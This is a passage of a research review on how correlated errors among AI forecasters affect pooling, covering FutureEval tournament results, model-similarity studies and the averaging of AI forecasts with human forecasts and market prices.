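The bias-information-noise model distinguishes kinds of error as well as amounts. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with forecasts of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Someone with no evidence should always say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss should say 50% if it is heads and 0% if it is tails, and this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. Someone who sees the first toss and an unrelated third one, and mistakes them for the two that count, says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information and 0.125 is noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, as when someone who believes that the coin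 lands heads 60% of the time says 36% instead of 25%.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity with a normal distribution, and the event happens if that quantity is above zero. Each forecaster has an interpretation of the evidence, also normally distributed. Bias is the difference between the average interpretation and the average hidden quantity, information is the covariance of the two, and noise is the remaining variance of the interpretation. To estimate these from data, Satopää and colleagues assume that members of a group are interchangeable, that questions are independent of one another, and that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. They applied the model to a large geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Training, teamwork and the selection of top performers all improved accuracy, mainly by reducing noise.

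In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the same model to methods of combining forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging reduces noise only if the noise differs between forecasters. If two bots overreact in the same way to the same irrelevant article, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error. The model can account for shared noise because it allows interpretations to be correlated within and between groups. Fitting it to forecasts from people and bots on the same questions would show whether the bots share information, which is harmless, or noise, which makes averaging less effective.

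### Correlated errors on other tasks

Studies of tasks with known answers avoid most of the luck in forecasting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models amounted to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the effective number of models was 2.4 and 2.5, and the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

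Kohli also compares the models with people, which Spiro's study does not. On the same three datasets, panels of ten human labels had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, which implies error correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. This is the best evidence here that models share more mistakes than people do, but the method favours people. Kohli drew the human labels at random from the same pool that defined the correct answer, so when most people make the same mistake, it counts as correct and a model that avoids it counts as wrong.

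Models from different developers also make correlated errors. Pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the randomness of the output hardly changed the results.

Kim and colleagues measured similarity on a much larger scale, using public records of how models answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. The method doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no forecasts, because two forecasters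 on the wrong side of such a question necessarily agree.

### Whether more accurate models are more alike

Kim and colleagues found in all three of their datasets that better models make more similar mistakes, so the bots on a panel could become more redundant as they improve. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer had the bigger effect, adding about 7 points compared with about 5 for accuracy.

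Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure takes the observed agreement above chance and divides it by the largest possible agreement above chance. It also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was no longer distinguishable from the scatter when they used a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which is a reason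 not to rely on divergence alone.

The most recent evidence concerns models that judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with leading commercial ones on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel of AI judges | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
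|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six commercial models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Commercial and open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The correlation between a commercial model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding the five weak judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models did even better by themselves. More independence is therefore not enough to make a panel better, at least when every judge has an equal vote.

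Wrong answer keys could account for much of this pattern. Suppose each leading model makes independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs, and another 4% of pairs are mislabelled. The models will appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.46, because they are all marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. A weak judge that errs on a third of the pairs would have a correlation of only 0.09 with them. These figures are close to those Hossain and colleagues observed, even though the judges in this example share no real mistakes. Wrong labels affect these benchmarks as luck affects forecasting, and both matter more for accurate models, which make fewer errors of their own.

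Hossain and colleagues tested how mislabelling affects the correlation between judges' errors. Flipping up to 10% of the labels at random raised the average correlation among their open-weight judges only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter. The correlation between commercial models also stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they measured difficulty using the open-weight judges, which are too weak to detect wrong labels well. They also used a newer version of the benchmark than Kohli, who avoided the newer version because language models had supplied some of its labels.

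On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three leading models matched only 71% of the labels, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. The models may be making the same mistakes, or they may share a view of safety that differs from the labellers'. More accurate models do seem to make more similar errors, since studies with different tasks and measures found the same pattern, but how much more similar remains uncertain.

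Averages can also hide how a pool divides into groups. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) studied models that forecast US COVID-19 cases, which were not language models, and found error correlations that were often above 0.95 within clusters of models but much weaker or negative between clusters.

### Where the similarity comes from

Spiro suggests that the three models make similar errors because they learned from much of the same public text, their developers trained them towards similar ideas of helpfulness, and they share the transformer design. The study doesn't test these explanations. Bots that search the web may also read the same articles.

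The evidence on training text is indirect. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often, but such models tend to share training data as well as design. Goel and colleagues partly separated the effects of data and design by studying Falcon3 Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer design. On their scale, where 0 means no more agreement than chance, its similarity to a transformer from the same developer was 0.06, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for transformers from Meta and Mistral. Shared data therefore seems to matter more than shared design. But all these scores are low, so any training text these small models shared did not make their errors very similar.

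The models were more similar when Goel and colleagues repeated the comparison with versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions. The similarity between the Falcon and Meta transformers rose from 0.04 to 0.17, and that between the Falcon and Mistral transformers from 0.02 to 0.16. The researchers suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. However, when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Their training was light and barely improved accuracy, so it is a weak test of how large companies' training affects similarity.

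Post-training can also push models in opposite directions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability of success in 60 short scenarios and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their score is the sum of the two minus 100, and they call a positive score optimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4 to 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones. A positive score means that a model overrates whichever outcome the question names, so the label is misleading. A model that gave success 70% and failure 15% would score −15 and count as a pessimist. The score is closer to a measure of the bias towards "yes" in Spiro's data, and the results suggest that this bias is common in newer models too.

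To find the source of the bias, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after post-training. The score fell in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family, by 15 to 41 points. Post-training evidently changes the bias, but these results don't support the idea that it makes every company's models lean the same way. The scenarios have no real outcomes, so the scores measure inconsistency, not forecasting error.

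Developers may be able to make models differ on purpose. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five versions of one open model on the same 7,076 forecasting questions, changing only the scoring rule that determined the reward. On 965 new questions, the five versions had Brier scores of 0.165 to 0.173, compared with 0.186 for the untrained model. Under the bias-information-noise model, the versions had different error profiles, even where their overall accuracy was similar. Their errors could still be strongly correlated, though. The main comparison also used only one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences.

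Step-by-step reasoning may also make AI forecasters' errors more similar. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason before answering, their average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Most AI forecasters reason this way, though their questions are harder than Kohli's, which asked whether one sentence follows from another.

The evidence on shared search results comes from experiments in which AI agents discuss a question. In one experiment covered by the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, agents that each received different evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more than agents that all received the same evidence. The survey recommends that studies of several agents report how much the evidence overlaps as well as how different the models are. The finding suggests that varying what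 bots read could make their errors less correlated, although herding in a discussion is not the same as error correlation between bots that work separately. Search may also reduce error correlation by supplying recent news that models without it all lack. Spiro's data can't show whether this effect is larger than the effect of sharing search results, because none of the three models could search.

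## What tournaments show about pools of AI forecasters

The models in Spiro's data lacked late news and may have memorised some outcomes. Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems because bots can search the web and answer questions before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus reports accuracy rather than error correlation for its FutureEval tournaments, but the results show whether pooling bots helps and roughly how many bots a pool needs.

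### How FutureEval compares bots with professionals

In *FutureEval* (2026), Metaculus runs major models on a fixed prompt and ranks them, developers enter their own bots in tournaments with prizes of $175,000 a year, and selected professionals answer some of the same questions to provide a human baseline.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus itself ran more than 60 of the bots, using one shared prompt with a range of models and search tools. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

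Metaculus then formed a bot team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that only bots had answered. Choosing them by their results on the 99 shared questions would have let some bots onto the team through luck on those questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score against the professionals for each season in which the two were compared.

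| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6, calculated from p = 0.935 |

The professionals scored higher in all six seasons, but the difference was not statistically significant in three of them. Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the bots clearly narrowed the gap. The further change in summer is not evidence of progress, because the summer result is less precise than the spring one, and Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the difference between the two results.

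Pooling seems to have helped the bots more than it helped the professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. Their average peer score, which compares a forecaster's log score with everyone else's, was 22.6. Six members of the bot team were among the top 20 individuals and averaged 18.0, and the other four ranked lower. Yet the two teams finished only 1.25 points apart, so the ten bots' errors must have partly cancelled out. The professionals had less to gain from taking a median because they had already seen one another's forecasts.

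### Why the largest bot teams did worse

Wilson tested the effect of team size by adding bots in order of their rank on the bot-only questions. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with differences too small to distinguish from noise. Scores declined as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50 bots. The summer results were similar: the top ten bots scored −0.26, teams of 30 or more did worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

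The gain of about 2.5 points from adding a second bot comes on top of any gain from repeated sampling, because many bots already combine repeated forecasts. Metaculus's own bots, for example, forecast each question five times and submit a combination of the answers.

The drop in performance among larger teams does not measure how correlated the forecasters' errors were, because average skill also fell as teams grew. Redundancy alone would have made performance level off rather than fall.

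Low skill alone doesn't fully explain the loss either, because independent errors would mostly cancel in a team of 274. Suppose any two bots have an error covariance of 0.48, as in the worked example, and the ten best each have an error variance of 0.6 while the other 264 each have 1.2. The average of the ten best then has an error variance of 0.492, and the average of all 274 is slightly better at 0.483. Metaculus uses medians and log scores, so the example applies only approximately. But a loss of almost 12 points suggests that the weaker bots make many of the same mistakes or lack the same information. One plausible cause is the large group of bots that share a prompt.

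The curves don't show how similar equally good bots are. Metaculus could test this by drawing teams of different sizes at random from bots with similar scores. Until then, the practical lesson applies only to open contests like this one, where an organiser who weights all entrants equally gets a much worse forecast than one who selects them by track record.

### Dividing a fixed number of forecasts among models

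Aitchison and colleagues varied the pool's membership but kept its size fixed. They used questions from Metaculus's Q2 2025 tournament. The five models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on other forecasting questions. They collected background material beforehand, put it into fixed prompts, and had each model forecast every question three times.

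They then divided the team's forecast into five equal shares, gave each model at most three, and scored all 101 possible teams. In the best team, the fine-tuned model had two shares and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had one each. Removing the fine-tuned model lowered the score by about 0.6 points, while removing Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7. This study's scale uses base-2 logarithms, so 1.7 points equals about 1.2 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale.

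Aitchison and colleagues limited each model to three shares, so the best team could not have relied on one model alone, although they emphasise that it never did. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis in which they varied the weights of three models in steps of 5%, including the cases where one model had all the weight. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Moving weight towards the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points, and the best mixture gave it 56%, Gemini 26% and GPT-5 18%. Combining two leading models with similar forecasts therefore improved little on using the better one, while adding a model with different training helped more. Some of the larger gain may reflect the fine-tuned model's own accuracy.

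These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the weights and scored them on the same 113 questions, so the best of the 101 teams came out ahead partly by luck. FutureEval avoids this problem by selecting its bot team on separate questions. The 113-question study gives no confidence intervals, but in the spring tournament, the gap between bots and professionals on 99 questions had an interval of plus or minus 3.6 points. The gap between two teams that share most of their members should vary less from question to question, but a 1.2-point advantage could still be due to chance.

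Each share is also the average of a model's three forecasts. The winning team of four models therefore uses 12 forecasts, while a team of two uses six, which gives the more varied teams an extra advantage. The result also comes from only one tournament, and the researchers work for Mantic, a forecasting company whose bot was in Metaculus's spring team. The builder of the highest-ranked open-source bot that season also included Grok for its low correlation with other models, but the tournament didn't test whether this helped.

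### Learning the weights from past questions

An organiser with a record of resolved questions could use it to estimate how much weight to give each forecaster, instead of searching for the best team by hand. Douven tested this with 15 models, none with search tools, on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network to combine the 15 forecasts, using 160 questions that had resolved before September 2025. Douven then tested both on the 94 questions that resolved later, after every model's training data ended.

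| Forecast on the 94 later questions | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 | – |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Answering 50% to everything | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |

The area under the curve is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not. A value of 0.5 means that the forecasts were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

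On these questions, answering 50% every time would have improved on the Brier score of the 15-model mean by 0.063. Logistic regression improved on it by 0.072, so most of the gain came from making the forecasts less confident. Douven attributes the benefit to combining models with different errors. The area under the curve gives that explanation some support, since it rose from chance level to 0.633, which with 94 questions is about two standard errors above chance. The regression thus seems to have extracted a little information that the plain average lost.

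A much simpler formula did almost as well, scoring 0.243 on the 94 questions. It was one of the results of Douven's automated search for short formulas that imitate the neural network. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a new probability. Its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%, so they cannot be badly overconfident. Douven also derived the formula from data that included about half of the test questions. Its success is therefore weak evidence that two models with complementary errors can replace a crowd of 15.

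Learning weights from old questions is also a problem because models may have memorised the outcomes. GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of questions that resolved before its training data ended and on 51% of those that resolved afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the 15 models on Douven's initial set of 208 questions but ninth on the 94 later ones, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Choosing a pool by testing models on past events may therefore select for memory. Live tournaments avoid this problem, but the organiser has to wait for the questions to resolve.

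The models in this study also lacked information that people had. Each model's Brier score was 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the market price on the date its training data ended. GPT-5.2 scored 0.338, for example, and the market 0.204. Better weights can reduce the error from overconfidence, but they cannot supply information that no member of the pool has. Bots with search would have had more of that information, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurate a pool of current bots would be.

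### Mixing models and mixing what they read

Pools can also differ in what their members read and whether members see one another's reasoning. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested both on 202 yes-or-no questions from the same Q2 2025 tournament. Each group had three forecasters, either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together or three copies of one of these models. The model that was copied rotated across the questions.

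For each question, the researchers had a model summarise public comments on Metaculus into three separate pieces of information. Every member received all three pieces in groups with shared information, while each member received a different piece in groups with divided information. Members first forecast independently, then read the other two members' forecasts and reasoning and could revise their own. The group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

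The table gives log loss, which is the log score without its minus sign, so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.693. The figures for individual members come from Schneider and Schramm's regression on the independent forecasts.

| Group of three | Average member, before discussion | Group median, before discussion | Group median, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, divided information | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.453 |
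| Different models, shared information | 0.529 | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Same model, divided information | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Same model, shared information | 0.540 | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Discussion improved the mixed groups by about 0.02, or two points on the head-to-head scale. The improvement was statistically significant only with shared information (p = 0.017), and would not be after a standard correction for testing four conditions. Groups of copies became slightly worse, though not significantly. With shared information, the changes in the two kinds of group differed by 0.04, about two and a half standard errors if the changes are independent. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model make correlated mistakes, so reading each other's reasoning gives them no new perspective.

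The forecasts made before discussion are better evidence on pooling. Taking the median of three copies that read the same material lowered log loss by only 0.015 compared with the average member. Using different models raised that gain to 0.028, giving copies different material raised it to 0.032, and doing both raised it to 0.067. Members of mixed groups were slightly less accurate when each saw only a third of the material, but their median was more accurate, as would be expected if their errors were less correlated.

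The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and some could be chance. The information also may not have helped members, since those with all three pieces were not significantly more accurate than those with none (p = 0.33 in the mixed groups). Dividing up information that members need could make each of them much less accurate, and this experiment can't show whether pooling would make up for the loss.

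Varying the search tool may be a safer way to vary what bots read. In the spring FutureEval tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. Their scores were close enough that Wilson attributes the differences to noise. An organiser could therefore spread bots across several search providers without an obvious loss of accuracy, but average scores can't show whether the bots' errors would be less correlated.

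A mixed group may also fail to beat copies of the best available model. With shared information, groups of three Claude Sonnets had a log loss of 0.437, compared with 0.501 for the mixed groups and 0.651 for groups of three Geminis. The comparison with the mixed groups is rough because each model's copies answered only a third of the questions, but a weak member can reduce a group's accuracy more than its different errors improve it.

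Discussion also means that the three bots are no longer independent forecasters, because they have read one another's reasoning. An organiser who wants to add them to a human panel would be safer entering their median as one forecast than counting each revised forecast separately.

### How much variety is worth

Replacing three copies of one model with three different models gained 2.4 to 4.2 points on the head-to-head scale before any discussion. Adding a second bot to the best one in spring 2026 gained a similar amount, about 2.5 points. These gains overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The bot team's score against the professionals improved by almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, while both the models and the tools around them got better. The questions also changed, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that better bots matter more than a more varied selection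 of existing ones.

The evidence therefore best supports a small pool of two to ten accurate bots that use different models and preferably different sources, chosen by their record on questions that resolved after their training data ended. FutureEval provides no reason to expect an eleventh bot to help, and adding hundreds of weaker ones clearly harms the pool. The limit of ten applies only to the bots that entered these contests, so a new bot that was equally accurate but made different mistakes could still improve a larger pool.

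Adding people to a pool of bots may diversify its errors more than adding another bot would. In spring 2026, the professionals outscored the bot team on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots nearly tied overall because they won many of their questions by larger margins. The teams had almost the same average accuracy but evidently did well on different questions.

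## What happens when AI and human forecasts are averaged

Two equally accurate teams that do well on different questions should do better together, but the size of the gain depends on how far apart their forecasts are. The two-group formula can be rewritten to show this. Let H and A be the Brier scores of the human and AI forecasts, w the weight on the AI forecast, and D the mean squared distance between the two forecasts. The Brier score of the mixture is:

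V(w) = (1 − w)H + wA − w(1 − w)D

The first two terms are the weighted mean of the two scores, and the last is the improvement from averaging. This version is easier to use than the original because an organiser can measure D directly instead of estimating a covariance.

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, averaging them equally improves the score by D/4. If the AI forecast is less accurate, giving it a small weight helps only when D is greater than A − H, and an equal average beats the people alone only when D is greater than twice A − H. Suppose the people score 0.10 and the AI scores 0.12. The typical distance between their forecasts (the square root of D) must then be more than 14 percentage points for a small AI weight to help, and more than 20 points for an equal average. These thresholds explain much of the disagreement between published tests.

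### Statistical models in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The largest experiment on hybrid aggregates took place before language models could forecast. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machine models could improve on crowds of people. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, one of the competing systems. From April to November, 1,085 people from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 398 questions on subjects such as elections, oil prices and flu cases. Of these, 547 used SAGE's platform and 538 formed a control group.

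SAGE's machine forecasts came from statistical models, mostly simple ones that extrapolate a series of past values. These models suited questions such as what petrol would cost in Nairobi in November 2019. About 45% of SAGE's questions had a clearly relevant series.

SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, and the control group's best scored 0.3398. Little of this 10% lead came from averaging people with machines. The control group used a different platform, run by the competition's evaluators, and saw neither charts nor machine forecasts. SAGE's best method also used both groups' forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people.

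Benjamin and colleagues later estimated how much each part of the system contributed to SAGE's lead. Applying SAGE's averaging method to the control group's forecasts produced about 31% of the lead. Adding SAGE's own human forecasters raised this to 97%. The machine forecasts accounted for the rest, a gain of only about 0.001.

That breakdown may understate the machines' contribution, because some of their information reached the average through people. About two thirds of SAGE's people could see a machine forecast on 177 of the questions. On questions that SAGE's strongest machine model covered, the combined forecasts of people who could see machine forecasts had a 6% better Brier score than those of people who couldn't. Adding machine forecasts at the averaging stage improved the score by 2 to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself.

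These gains seem small given how much machine and human errors differ. The question-by-question scores of the best machine model and a human-only average had a correlation of only 0.3, even though some questions are hard for everyone. The gains are small partly because faulty data sometimes led the models to make extreme forecasts that were badly wrong. Such mistakes lower the correlation but also make the models less accurate, so they don't help the average.

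A low correlation would be more useful to an organiser who knew in advance which questions suit the machine. Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of a question that would predict this and found no clear pattern. Late in the season they trained a model to identify the questions on which the machine would beat the crowd, but it did only slightly better than chance (area under the curve of 0.60).

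In SAGE's best method, one machine forecast had the same weight as eight average people on time-series questions and four on other questions. Against eight recent forecasts from average people, a time-series model had half the total weight, and against 72 it had a tenth. It makes sense for the machine's share to fall as the crowd grows, because an average of few people contains more error for the machine to offset. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted random users to simulate a smaller crowd, including machine forecasts prevented much of the loss in accuracy. Machine forecasts are therefore likely to be more useful to an organiser with many questions and few people than to one with a large crowd on every question.

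### The first mixtures with language models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 language models with 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that began in October 2023. The median forecast scored 0.20 for the models and 0.19 for the people (lower is better). With so few questions, the researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08, so this is weak evidence of equal accuracy. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, which suggests that the weaker models made the median worse.

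A second study compared two ways of using the median human forecast. In the first, GPT-4 and Claude 2 made their own forecasts, then received the human median and could revise. The second was an equal average of each model's original forecast and the human median.

| Model | Original forecast | Revised forecast | Equal average of original forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
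| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Showing the models the human median forecast improved their scores by 17 to 28%, but simply averaging the AI and human forecasts worked better. The advantage was statistically significant for both models (p = 0.011 and 0.001). However, the test treated three runs on each question as separate observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence from 31 questions.

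The human median clearly improved the models' forecasts, but it is less clear that the models improved the human median. The median in this study came from a later date than the first study's, so it was more accurate than 0.19. An equal average can't score worse than the mean of its two parts' scores, so with GPT-4 at 0.17 and the mixture at 0.13, the human median must have scored about 0.09 or higher. If it scored between 0.09 and 0.13, it was more accurate alone than when averaged with GPT-4. Both models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

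### AI forecasts and market prices

More recent tests have used prediction market prices as the human forecast. These prices are hard to improve on because traders who think a price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater, which has an interest in showing that its forecasts add something to market prices. Ten agents search the news separately and each give a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements between the agents and searches again to resolve them. A final step extremizes the result by moving it away from 50%, because the researchers found that language models hedge too much.

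Averaging repeated runs of the same system produced a modest gain. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140 (lower is better). The formula for correlated forecasters gives a score of about 0.1135 for an unlimited number of runs, so ten runs achieve nine tenths of the possible gain. These figures imply that individual runs varied by about seven percentage points around the system's average. Extremizing the ten-run mean helped more than averaging had, lowering the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

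Alur and colleagues then tested mixtures of the system's forecast and the market price. Their main test used 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology. The system forecast each market as of five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. They chose non-negative weights, adding up to one, that minimised the Brier score. To score the mixture fairly, they predicted each question with weights fitted to the other questions. They repeated the test on 76 of ForecastBench's market questions.

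*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, includes a similar test with fixed weights. Its AI forecast is the mean of four models' forecasts. One of its two weights, 20% for the AI, comes from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, who found that combining model and crowd forecasts could be more accurate than using either alone.

| Test | AI alone | Market alone | AI weight | Mixture |
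|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 33% (fitted) | 0.106 |
| AIA Forecaster, ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 87% (fitted) | 0.079 |
| ForecastGym, last forecast | 0.219 | 0.176 | 20% (fixed) | 0.179 |
| ForecastGym, last forecast | 0.219 | 0.176 | 50% (fixed) | 0.189 |

On the liquid markets, the mixture of AI forecast and market price was more accurate than either alone, even though the AI was less accurate than the market. The scores imply that the AI forecast and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points. D, their mean squared difference, is therefore about 0.043, almost three times the 0.015 gap between the AI's score and the market's. An equal average would also have beaten the market, with a score of about 0.107.

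The best weight for the AI forecasts is uncertain, though it seems likely to be positive. Alur and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47, but the five forecasts for each market are not independent, so the correct interval is wider unless the researchers allowed for this. At least one of the published limits is also slightly wrong. The AI and market weights sum to 1, so the market's interval of 0.53 to 0.80 implies a lower limit of 0.20 for the AI, not 0.12.

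In the ForecastGym test, the models added nothing. Both mixtures imply that the models were typically 18 to 19 points from the market price, almost as far as in the Bridgewater test. But their score was 0.043 worse than the market's, which is more than D (about 0.034), so no positive AI weight could have improved on the price. When the models disagreed with the market, it was mostly because they were wrong. When *ForecastGym* counts all forecasts instead of only the last ones, the 20% mixture scores 0.200 and the market 0.199, practically a tie.

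The two tests used different systems, questions and dates, so comparing them can't establish why one mixture worked. Accuracy is a likely reason, since the AIA Forecaster's score was 14% worse than the market's, while the four-model mean was 24% worse. An AI forecast won't necessarily improve a good human one just because it comes from a different source.

### How double counting distorts a mixture

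On ForecastBench's market questions, the AIA Forecaster got 87% of the weight, and the mixture did no better than the AI alone. Alur and colleagues concluded that the market price added no information to their system's forecasts. But the system had apparently already seen the price. They report the effect of supplying it in a separate comparison on the same kind of questions:

| Forecast | Without the market price | With the market price |
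|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The score of 0.075 in the mixture test matches that of the AI version given the market price. Supplying the price had improved the AI's score by 0.010, so the traders' information mattered. That information was already in the AI's forecast, so averaging had little to add.

An AI forecast that is partly based on the crowd forecast needs a higher weight in the average, because only part of it is the AI's own analysis. If half of the AI forecast comes from the crowd, it needs a weight of 46% for the AI's own analysis to make up 23% of the average.

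A fitted weight is therefore a poor measure of the AI's contribution if the AI has read the crowd's forecast. The 87% includes the traders' contribution as well as the system's own. The mixture's worse score isn't good evidence against averaging either. On the questions used for fitting, the mixture could not have done worse than the AI alone, because the method allowed an AI weight of 100%. The worse score presumably came from estimating the weight on so few questions. With 76 questions, even the superforecasters' lead over the market (0.074 against 0.097) was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

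Showing an AI the crowd's forecast can still be a good way to combine the two. An equal average of the market price and the AI's forecast made without seeing that price would have matched the score of 0.075 only if the two typically differed by about 25 points. If they differed by 21 points, as on the liquid markets, the average would have scored about 0.080, which is worse. Asking this system to revise the price may therefore have worked better than averaging, although averaging worked better for GPT-4 and Claude 2.

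Most AI systems do not improve on the market prices they are given. Dominus found that by August 2026, 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price they were given. No forecaster had clearly beaten it after accounting for the number tested.

It is safest to record the AI's forecast before it sees the crowd's, as Schoenegger and colleagues did. The organiser can then use the same questions to test both averaging the two forecasts and letting the AI revise its own. Keeping the crowd's forecast out of the AI's research is harder. In the experiments where the AI was not given market prices, Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, but news articles may still quote market odds.

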